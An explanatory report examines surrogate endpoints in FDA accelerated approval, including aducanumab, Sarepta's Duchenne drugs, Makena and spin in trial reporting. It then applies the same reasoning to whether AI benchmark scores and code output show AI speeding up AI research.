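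Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space*, argue that Massie's analysis was mistaken because it used only part of the data and did not adjust for differences between patients at the start. Biogen's analysis used all the data and adjusted for those differences. It found significant correlations in EMERGE, though they were too weak to predict an individual patient's outcome, and none in ENGAGE.

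Dickson and colleagues also object that Massie compared patients when the FDA needed to compare treatment groups. They are right about this, because a marker with a weak individual-level association can still have a strong trial-level association.

But the comparison of treatment groups, which used nine dose groups from three aducanumab trials, was also weak evidence. Groups that lost more plaque generally declined less, but the high-dose group in ENGAGE lost a lot of plaque and had no benefit. The FDA treated that group as an anomaly. It was one of only two large groups assigned to the high dose, so setting it aside removes half of the best evidence on the dose the FDA approved. Groups in the same trial also share a placebo group, so an unusual placebo result would affect all of them. Massie's correlations were not the best test of the surrogate, but he was right that aducanumab's own trials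 did not reliably support it.

### What the congressional investigation found

Staff of the House committees investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. Nobody knows the full number because the FDA kept incomplete records.

The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, so advisers who expected an independent assessment were reading text that the applicant had helped write. The agency had produced joint briefing documents only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff sent Biogen drafts of the agency's responses and once asked the company to move an agency-written paragraph into Biogen's section. The statisticians who doubted the drug first saw the document two or three days before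 their comments were due.

FDA officials had found much of the same in an internal review they finished eight days before the approval. They called the collaboration unusual but found nothing inappropriate in the contacts before the application, given how badly patients needed a treatment. They concluded that the joint document had been a mistake because the agency's reviewers disagreed about the data. The FDA told the committees that conversations like the one between Dunn and Sandrock are common at conferences. In an open letter, Sandrock said that Biogen welcomed a formal review of its dealings with the agency.

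Dunn and a colleague also defended accelerated approval in general, writing that later studies had confirmed a benefit "in a high proportion of instances", as quoted by Alzforum. For cancer drugs, that is true only if a second surrogate endpoint counts as confirmation.

The investigators also criticised the drug's label, which at first covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though the trials had included only people in the early stages. The FDA had suggested the broad wording. Biogen's staff worried about unknown risks to sicker patients and about the company's credibility, but minutes from July 2020 record "NO plan to push back". The FDA told the committees that it had no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in the early stages. But binding to amyloid in later stages wouldn't show that people with advanced disease benefit. The agency also wanted to avoid excluding patients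 whose disease progressed during treatment. A month after the approval, following public criticism, Biogen asked for a narrower label and the FDA agreed.

### Price, Medicare and the end of the drug

Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. Its consultants had advised that prices above $40,000 would bring in the most revenue, while prices of $15,000 to $20,000 would reach the most patients. The company told its board that annual sales could peak at $18 billion and that the drug might cost Medicare $12 billion in one year.

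Sales of aducanumab in 2021 were $3 million. Several major hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to use or cover the drug, and Biogen cut the price to $28,200, effective January 2022. Its chief executive conceded that the original price had been wrong. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab only for patients in approved studies, which eliminated most of the drug's market. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month and then dismantled most of its sales operation.

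The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to finish a confirmatory trial. The trial was meant to verify that monthly doses slow decline on the CDR-SB, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would end both the trial and sales of the drug. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments, including lecanemab, and that neither safety nor effectiveness was the reason. *Reinventing “N” in the A/T/N framework* instead attributes both Medicare's restriction and the withdrawal to insufficient evidence on cognition. The two explanations are compatible, since stronger evidence might have persuaded Medicare to pay and given Biogen a reason to continue.

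It is still unknown whether aducanumab helps patients, because its confirmatory trial stopped without an answer. The LAGOON trial of lurbinectedin, by contrast, ran to completion and found no survival benefit. The FDA accepted an uncertain surrogate for aducanumab on the condition that Biogen would find out whether patients benefited. Accelerated approval depends on this exchange, which failed because Biogen stopped before it found out.

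### The surrogate's record across drugs

Anti-amyloid drugs failed repeatedly for years, but some of these failures reveal little about plaque removal, because a trial can't show whether removing plaque helps if the drug doesn't remove it. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues note that the earlier antibodies to reach large trials did not reduce plaque, and that those trials enrolled people at later stages of the disease and some with no amyloid at all.

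BACE inhibitors, pills that block an enzyme the body needs to make amyloid beta, are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. One, verubecestat, lowered amyloid beta in spinal fluid by more than 60 percent, yet patients did no better than on placebo and did worse on some tests. Supporters of amyloid removal can reply that these drugs slow the production of new amyloid but clear little existing plaque, and that the enzyme has other functions in the brain. Even so, a regulator who accepted lower amyloid as a surrogate, regardless of how a drug achieved it, would have approved a useless or harmful drug.

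Gantenerumab is closer to a direct counterexample because it is a plaque-clearing antibody. *Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that the drug removed plaque robustly but did not show clinical efficacy. The meta-analysis also finds that anti-amyloid antibodies as a class slow decline modestly, mainly because of lecanemab and donanemab.

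Lecanemab's main trial, Clarity AD, had 1,795 participants. After 18 months, patients on the drug had worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB and those on placebo by 1.66, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. The difference of 0.45 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67) means 27 percent less decline. Donanemab produced a difference of about 0.7 points in its trial. Lecanemab also received accelerated approval based on amyloid removal in January 2023, but its makers had already announced the Clarity AD result, and the FDA converted it to full approval within six months.

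Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*, carried out the trial-level test that the FDA lacked in 2021. They took 39 dose-placebo comparisons from 23 randomised trials of seven antibodies and related the effect on amyloid in each to the effect on the CDR-SB. The fitted line had a slope of 1.41 (95 percent credible interval 0.60 to 2.21) and passed close to the origin, so a drug with no effect on amyloid should have little or no effect on decline. A drug that lowers the amyloid ratio by 0.2 more than placebo would, on this line, reduce worsening on the CDR-SB by about 0.3 points.

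The scatter around the line was small, with a variance of 0.02. If the line and the scatter were known exactly, the surrogate threshold effect would be a reduction of about 0.18 in the amyloid ratio, which aducanumab's high dose exceeded in both trials. But the slope is uncertain, and at the lower end of its interval, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would rise to about 0.41, a far larger reduction than aducanumab achieved.

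The relationship also depended on the clinical scale. It was weak for one of the other common cognitive tests and undetectable for a second, although fewer trials reported those scores. When Ren and colleagues analysed each antibody separately, none showed a clear relationship. When they also used data from the other antibodies to inform each estimate, they found a moderate relationship for aducanumab and lecanemab, but still none for donanemab, which had few trials, or for bapineuzumab, which had about as much data as aducanumab and lecanemab.

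The strong result across all the antibodies may partly reflect other differences between older and newer trials. The newer drugs remove more plaque, but their trials also chose patients at an earlier stage and confirmed that they had amyloid, and either change could have improved the clinical results. Ren and colleagues conclude that amyloid reduction could serve as a surrogate but does not guarantee a benefit, particularly for new drugs. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) supports this use more strongly and reports a consistent relationship across several of the newer antibodies, but Biogen paid for the review and Biogen employees helped write it.

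In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reached the opposite conclusion, that removing amyloid does not seem to be associated with clinically meaningful effects. The review pooled 17 trials, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that 15 of them tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate the average effect of the class but a poor way to test whether removing plaque helps, because it averages antibodies that clear most of the plaque with antibodies that clear almost none. An independent appraisal, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (2026), accepts the analyses as careful and correctly done but calls the inference about amyloid removal the review's most contested element.

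### Whether the benefit matters to patients

Cochrane also judged the drugs' effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months to be "trivial", and their effect on daily function "small at best". Lecanemab's average benefit of 0.45 points is slightly less than the smallest step in any of the six CDR-SB ratings. A family would probably not notice a difference that small between visits.

Supporters answer that the drug's effect should be compared with how much patients decline, not with the length of the scale. In Clarity AD the placebo group worsened by only 1.66 points, so a drug would have had to prevent 60 percent of the decline to make a one-point difference. If patients decline at a steady rate, those on lecanemab were at the same stage after 18 months as the placebo group was after about 13. Some people would value five more months in the early stages of dementia. The gain would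 be larger if the gap kept widening with longer treatment, but an 18-month trial cannot show whether it does.

*Aducanumab produced a clinically meaningful benefit in association with amyloid lowering* (Cummings, Aisen et al., 2021) made a similar case for aducanumab a month before its approval. In EMERGE, the ability to carry out daily activities declined 40 percent less in patients on the high dose than in those on placebo, a difference that relatives might well notice. In ENGAGE, the difference was 18 percent and not statistically significant.

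Patients also have to weigh the side effects. Scans showed brain swelling in about 35 percent of patients on high-dose aducanumab, and in 65 percent of those with two copies of the APOE ε4 variant. Most had no symptoms, but about 1.5 percent of the high-dose patients had a serious event of this kind. Applied Clinical Trials reports that, across the antibodies in the Cochrane review, deaths and serious adverse events were no more common than on placebo at 18 months.

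Swelling could also bias the results, because patients who develop it may guess that they are on the drug and describe their abilities more optimistically. The EMERGE raters did not know who had swelling. When FDA reviewers excluded every assessment made after swelling appeared, the estimated benefit rose from 22 to 33 percent, although this removed about 40 percent of the high-dose data. Optimistic reporting therefore probably doesn't explain the EMERGE result.

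## How firms gain while benefit is still unknown

Aducanumab earned Biogen very little because most payers refused to cover it. When payers do cover a drug with accelerated approval, the company earns money from the first prescription, whether or not the drug later proves to help anyone. A failed confirmatory trial can end that income, so a company whose drug doesn't work earns more if the trial runs late.

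### What time is worth to a company

Companies usually patent a drug near its discovery, so part of the patent term passes during the trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, although extensions can restore some of the lost time. If a drug that needs survival trials is approved 12 years after filing, the company has eight years of protected sales left, and a surrogate endpoint that saves three years would raise that to eleven. The price of priority review vouchers gives some idea of what this time is worth. A voucher shortens the FDA's review of a drug by four to six months, and the Institute for Progress reports that vouchers routinely sell for more than $100 million.

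Approval also tends to raise the company's share price, because investors pay for expected sales. This matters most to small companies with a single product. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper from an institute that assesses the value of drugs, describe how such companies depend on payments that investors release when a trial makes progress. One of them, Stealth BioTherapeutics, laid off 30 percent of its staff after the FDA rejected its drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The FDA later granted accelerated approval based on a measure of knee muscle strength. Stealth needed that approval to fund its confirmatory trials, because it had planned to pay for them by selling the voucher it expected to receive with approval.

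Suppose a drug with $500 million in annual sales would fail its confirmatory trial, and the FDA would remove it from the market as soon as the result arrived. If the result came three years late, the company would take in an extra $1.5 billion in revenue.

A real company doesn't know whether its drug will fail. Let $p$ be the probability of failure, and let $g$ be the extra sales per year, in millions of dollars, that a successful trial would bring, perhaps because more insurers would cover the drug. Each year of delay gains $500 million if the drug fails and loses $g$ if it works. On average, delay raises sales when

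$$500p > (1-p)g$$

If a trial has even odds of success, the company gains by hurrying it only if success would double the drug's sales. If the risk of failure is 20 percent, a 25 percent rise in sales would be enough. Companies therefore have the least reason to hurry trials of the drugs they doubt most, even though patients most need the results of those trials.

A company can profit from a delayed trial without planning the delay. Trials of drugs already on sale recruit slowly, and the company loses little by not paying to speed them up. The researcher Liu told RAPS that after conversion to regular approval, companies have "limited incentives to study clinical outcomes" because the results might be negative.

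Companies seldom fight to keep a drug on sale after its trial has failed. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly with the company's agreement, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Across all diseases, companies have contested only three proposed withdrawals of accelerated approvals. The most recent, of Pepaxto, took seven months, while Makena's took 30. Most of what companies can earn from delay therefore comes before the trial result arrives.

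### Spending on unconfirmed drugs

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) estimates that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue confirmatory trials (*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Medicare accounted for more than $14 billion of this, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

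That is about $250 million per drug per year, half of what the invented drug earns, and the total leaves out private insurers. But some of the drugs may work, and the total appears to cover all four years even for drugs whose trials became overdue partway through, so it overstates what firms earned from the delays.

Naci and colleagues could check whether cancer drugs given accelerated approval extended survival, because results from many of the trials were by then available. They estimated that early access cost Medicare $20.1 billion more than standard treatment between 2012 and 2022. About $6.7 billion of that went on uses in which the drug extends survival, and $11.9 billion on uses in which it does not. Only $2.9 billion went on uses that later lost their approval, so counting withdrawals alone would miss most of the spending on uses that don't extend survival.

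The average cost was about $263,000 per year of life gained, but it ranged from $26,000 in melanoma to $4.5 million in breast cancer. The breast cancer figure is high partly because the drugs that didn't extend survival stayed unconfirmed for longer, taking an average of 36 months to reach conversion or withdrawal, compared with 16 months for those that did. The incentive to delay could explain this difference, but so could the fact that trials detect large benefits sooner. The comparison also covers only six uses.

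### How trial length steers research

Trial length also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, studied cancer research, where trials in late-stage disease finish sooner than trials of early treatment or prevention. They found that private investment is skewed away from projects with longer trials. Their model gives two possible reasons: companies may be too impatient, and a fixed patent term leaves less protected time after a long trial. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the public sector is more willing to fund these longer projects.

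Surrogate endpoints can correct some of this. According to the Institute for Progress's summary of the study, 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53 percent for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The two groups differ in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. The economists also estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, Roin called the increase in investment where good surrogates exist "dramatic" and said it means lives saved.

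Patent expiry is a strong argument for surrogates, particularly for preventive drugs. If a cancer takes 20 years to develop and a company has to wait for deaths, its patent will expire before it has a result. A good surrogate could make such a drug worth developing.

A company saves as much time with a bad surrogate as with a good one, provided the FDA accepts it. Williams told SciTechDaily that the team recommended surrogates only where mainstream medicine had already accepted them. Companies also have little reason to find out which markers are good, because validation is expensive and competitors can use the result for free. The Institute for Progress gives the example of bone density in osteoporosis. Trials had measured it for decades before the project to qualify it as a surrogate began in 2013, and the project succeeded only in December 2025.

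### Sarepta's drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Patients' muscles waste away because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscle needs. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen (Exondys 51) to make the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin. The idea came from Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which patients typically have shortened but partly working dystrophin at 10 to 50 percent of normal levels.

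Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent of normal to be reasonably likely to help. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that eteplirsen achieved less than 1 percent, and that patients showed no improvement in how far they could walk in six minutes.

The FDA approved Sarepta's drug anyway in 2016. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reconstructs the decision from the agency's files. Sarepta had first sought accelerated approval based on patients' mobility. The FDA decided this was not feasible and let the company rely on dystrophin, which had been a secondary measure. The FDA's outside advisers voted eight to six that Sarepta had not provided substantial evidence of an effect likely to predict benefit. Three of the six who sided with the company were consumer and patient representatives. The FDA's review team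 also opposed approval.

The director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the team, arguing in part that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to continue research on this drug or similar ones. A senior official formally disputed the decision, but the commissioner upheld it. Approval can pay for research, as the work on trial length suggests. But Sarepta's need for money was not evidence that eteplirsen worked, and families and insurers were paying for it as a treatment.

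Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but had produced no result by April 2026. Meanwhile, its approval became a precedent for three more Duchenne drugs, two of them Sarepta's, which the FDA approved between 2019 and 2021 based on similar changes in dystrophin. One clinical reviewer saw no clear evidence that the drug under review met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. In November 2025 Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its later drugs of this type. After 96 weeks, patients on them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on placebo. The company still plans to seek full approval.

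Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy, costs $3.2 million per patient and received accelerated approval in 2023 for children who could still walk. In its confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treated children got faster at standing up and at covering ten metres, but the trial was neither large enough nor designed to support conclusions about either measure. Parents and patient groups argued that these gains mattered to them. The FDA converted the approval to a regular one for patients who could walk and added an accelerated approval for those who could not.

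Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The FDA, under new leadership, bypassed its usual procedure for withdrawing a drug and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk. By then nearly 1,000 patients had received the therapy. Because patients take it only once, withdrawing it later cannot help those already treated, and Sarepta keeps the revenue from their treatment.

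Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reports that Sarepta has lost most of its market value in two years and that Elevidys sales are falling. An early approval doesn't guarantee lasting profits, but Sarepta had by then been selling eteplirsen for almost a decade.

### From a marker result to a claim of progress

A company or research team also has to describe its results to doctors, patients and investors. Researchers call it "spin" when a report stresses benefits or plays down bad results in ways that could mislead readers.

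*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 trials of treatments for multiple myeloma. Only one used overall survival as its main endpoint, and 68 used progression, tumour response or traces of remaining cancer. Two reviewers checked each trial against a list of misleading reporting practices, known as spin, and found that 25 trials (35 percent) used at least one. The rate was 64 percent among trials that missed their main endpoint and 20 percent among those that met it.

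The most common practice was optimistic wording, such as calling a non-significant result a "trend toward improvement". The second most common was emphasising a secondary endpoint that looked better. One trial was redesigned partway through, which made its main endpoint, progression-free survival, impossible to assess. In their abstract, the researchers emphasised that 51.7 percent of patients had responded and called the treatment "encouraging", though progression-free survival was only 4.4 months. The response rate was accurate, but it gave a misleading impression of how patients fared.

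Measuring several markers makes it more likely that a useless drug will look good on at least one. If the chance is 5 percent for any one marker, it is 23 percent for five independent markers. Myeloma markers tend to move together, so the real risk is smaller. Trial reports also often omit any discussion of whether the marker is valid. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials in which 17 percent had a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed its validity.

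Spin usually starts in the scientific paper. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to press release to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news stories with the same spin. Of the 24 abstracts without spin, only three had a press release that added it.

Spin also changes what readers believe. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, people read news stories either as published or after researchers had removed the spin and added cautions. For stories about late-stage trials, readers of the original versions rated the treatment's likely benefit at 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.9 for readers of the edited versions. Some of this gap comes from the added cautions, so it doesn't measure the effect of spin alone.

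### Fraud, optimism and lawful use of the rules

Spin also occurs without a profit motive. Singstock and colleagues found it in eight of 12 trials funded only by nonprofit organisations, compared with 14 of 54 with at least some industry funding. The nonprofit trials missed their main endpoints more often, and once the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, funding was no longer clearly associated with spin. Academics also want their treatments to work, and many probably believe their own descriptions of the results.

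In November 2026 the FDA rejected a Duchenne cell therapy from another company, Capricor, for the second time. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the agency accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including after-the-fact changes to the statistical plan and breaches of blinding, which is meant to conceal who is getting the treatment. The allegations may not amount to fraud even if they are true. Eteplirsen's analysis also changed after its trial began, which raises a similar risk of error, but the FDA itself had asked for new analyses.

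Companies can also keep an unproven drug on sale without breaking any rule. Makena's confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The manufacturer refused to withdraw the drug, saying it served an unmet need and deserved more study. It asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. A second committee then voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023. The company may have sincerely believed in Makena, but stricter penalties for fraud would not have shortened the wait, because the company had a right to the hearing whatever its motive and could sell the drug in the meantime.

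HHS OIG reviewed 24 drugs and found serious concerns about how the FDA had used accelerated approval for only three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena. That share probably overstates how common such cases are, since the investigators chose ten of the 24 because interviewees had already raised concerns about them. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define in advance which applications must go to its internal accelerated approval council. The FDA disagreed, and in May 2026 HHS OIG closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

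## The steps from a benchmark score to faster AI research

A drug trial that reports a marker leaves readers one inference to make, from the marker to the patient. Getting from a benchmark score to the claim that AI is speeding up AI research takes four:

- A model that scores higher is also better at real research work.
- Researchers who use the better model get more done.
- Research advances faster when researchers get more done.
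- Faster research makes new models improve faster.

The AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

Uncertainty grows along such a chain even when every step is strong. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between score and ability, between ability and researchers' output, and between output and research progress. If each quantity depends on the one before it in a straight line, plus unrelated chance variation, the correlations multiply:

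$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.51$$

The square of this correlation is 0.26, so the score would account for about a quarter of the variation in research progress. Adding the step to model improvement, with an equally strong correlation, would lower that share to 17 percent.

That calculation is fairly optimistic because it assumes that the chance variation at different steps is unrelated, which may be false. Without that assumption, three correlations of 0.8 are compatible with any overall correlation from −0.35 to 1. As in the surrogate paradox in medicine, the overall correlation can be negative even when the correlation at every step is positive.

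### From scores to real work

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, which researchers should state and test. For a software benchmark, these assumptions include that the model didn't see the answers in training, that the chosen tasks represent software work in general, and that the results would hold on a different but equally reasonable set of tasks.

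Medical chatbots can do well when tested alone and still not help the people who use them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) re-analysed a trial of chatbots that help people identify medical conditions. Given a complete description of the case, the models named the right condition 95 percent of the time. People who conversed with the models named it 34 percent of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

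Raman and colleagues divided this gap by relaxing one assumption at a time. Accuracy fell to 83 percent when patients rather than doctors wrote the questions, and to 64 percent when the information came out over several turns of conversation. A better benchmark could include both conditions. The remaining 30 points of the gap depended on what people did with the advice, which no benchmark can measure. These figures come from one case, and coding is easier to test in isolation than medicine. But a researcher also has to decide what to ask a model for and when to trust the result.

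### Testing an evaluation the way medicine tests a marker

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, treats the step from score to real use as a surrogate problem. A company that wants to change its AI support agent can quickly run the old and new versions on a fixed set of tasks, or it can take longer and give each version to randomly chosen customers, then count how many have problems that stay solved. Each change is like a drug trial, with one effect on the score and another on customers. The company can rely on the score alone only if effects on the score predicted effects on customers across many similar past changes, which is the trial-level association from medicine.

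Schultzberg distinguishes it from three other things people mean when they call an evaluation valid:

| Kind of validity | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Output-level | An AI judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on the same answers |
| Cross-system | A benchmark's ranking of different models and people's ranking of them |
| Unit-level | A user's score and the same user's outcome, within one trial |
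| Trial-level | The effects of many changes on the score and their effects on the outcome |

Developers usually check output-level and cross-system validity, but neither shows whether a gain will carry over. Suppose an AI judge agrees with human experts about every reply the support agent writes. A change to the agent could still raise the score without increasing the number of problems solved, by improving replies to easy questions that customers would have solved on their own.

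Noise makes the trial-level association hard to measure. In Schultzberg's example, 80 percent of the variation in measured score effects is real, and only 50 percent of the variation in measured customer effects is. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the company will observe about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

and may discard a good evaluation. Subtracting the known noise corrects this, provided the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If the company computes both from the same customer sessions, they may not be. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, Schultzberg's corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.60.

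Testing more replies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for a biased judge. Suppose an update raises the share of good replies from 63 to 65 percent. The judge wrongly passes 5 percent of bad replies from either version, but it passes 90 percent of good replies from the old version and only 87 percent from the new one, perhaps because the new style is less familiar. It therefore passes 58.55 percent of all replies from the old version and 58.30 percent from the new one, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point.

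Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was clicks. Across 183 headline changes, $R^2$ was 0.023 even after correction for noise. The surrogate threshold effect was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no gain in rating could have justified skipping the test on readers.

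The evaluation scored informativeness, not appeal, so this result is no reason to reject benchmarks. A headline that gives away the story may leave readers less reason to click. The example shows that a precise measurement can still be a poor surrogate, and that the method detects this.

For AI research, Schultzberg's most relevant warning is about mixing unlike cases. In one constructed example, there are two classes of change, and within each class a change's effect on the score is not associated with its effect on the outcome. But one class has higher average effects on both, so pooling the classes produces an $R^2$ of 0.81. Schultzberg calls validating benchmarks across different models "the extreme case" of this problem. The best models of 2026 beat those of 2023 on almost any test and are more useful in almost any job, so nearly every benchmark will correlate with usefulness across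 these models. That correlation is little help in judging whether a five-point gain by the newest model will speed up research.

### The bottleneck formula

A model that is good at real work may still speed up only part of it. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall effect. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

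$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours instead of 20. The other 20 hours of work remain, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours and the researcher is 1.78 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Anthropic reports that human review became this kind of bottleneck as its staff produced more code.

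The ceiling rises as AI takes on more kinds of work, from 2 when AI speeds up half the work to 10 when it speeds up nine-tenths. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their economic model if task automation advances fast enough.

Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but when one kind of work takes less time, people tend to do more of it.

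### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how large the real gain could be.

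Kwa estimates what he calls researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything at twice the speed. In the simplest version, if code output rises by a factor $M$ and researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$$

This figure assumes that researchers spent half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. It is well above the 1.78 from Amdahl's law because the extra code has some value of its own. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double their useful code, and they would have no reason to write eight times as much. Since they did write that much, Kwa infers that it was worth their time.

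To check this, Kwa varied how well code can substitute for other research work, which economists measure by an elasticity $\sigma$. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that more of one makes up better for less of the other. If coding is $g$ times faster per hour, then

$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

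With $M$ fixed at eight, each value of $\sigma$ implies a coding speed, a share of time spent coding and an uplift:

| $\sigma$ | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa considers the top row implausible because it would mean that Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more. The uplift barely changes across the other rows, but only because the eightfold rise in code output happens to be close to $e^2$ (7.39), the value at which the effect of $\sigma$ cancels out. If code output had risen fortyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.6 to 11 for $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 2.

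The share of time spent coding matters more. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. At 30 percent the simple formula gives 1.9, and at 70 percent it gives 4.3. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gave 2.3 to 2.7. He settled on a central estimate of about 2.5.

The main objections concern the eightfold figure. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI, by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6 (95 percent confidence interval). If the factor is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two, because code output more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, a period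 when AI was already writing most of the code.

Much of the new code may also be worth little. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A well-written tool can pass review even if nobody needed it, so this guess doesn't necessarily imply a large drop in code quality, although one reader argued that it does. Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, made 800 fixes in April 2026 that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they weren't worth four years of an engineer's time if nobody would have spent that long on them.

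Kwa's inference also depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. They may be writing more code partly because coding with AI is fun. If the gains are concentrated among staff who don't do research, research has sped up less than you would infer from the average.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had put too much weight on one metric. Rush reckoned that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than eight, and "the argument falls apart". Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. But Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with thinking, writing or planning experiments. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, his estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

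### From researchers' output to research progress

AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and coding tools don't provide it. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace of research by $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77. (The similarity to the 1.78 from Amdahl's law is a coincidence.) Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress, even though its researchers felt much more productive.

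The exponents are still very uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labour can make up for scarce computing power. The two versions of their model gave divergent results.

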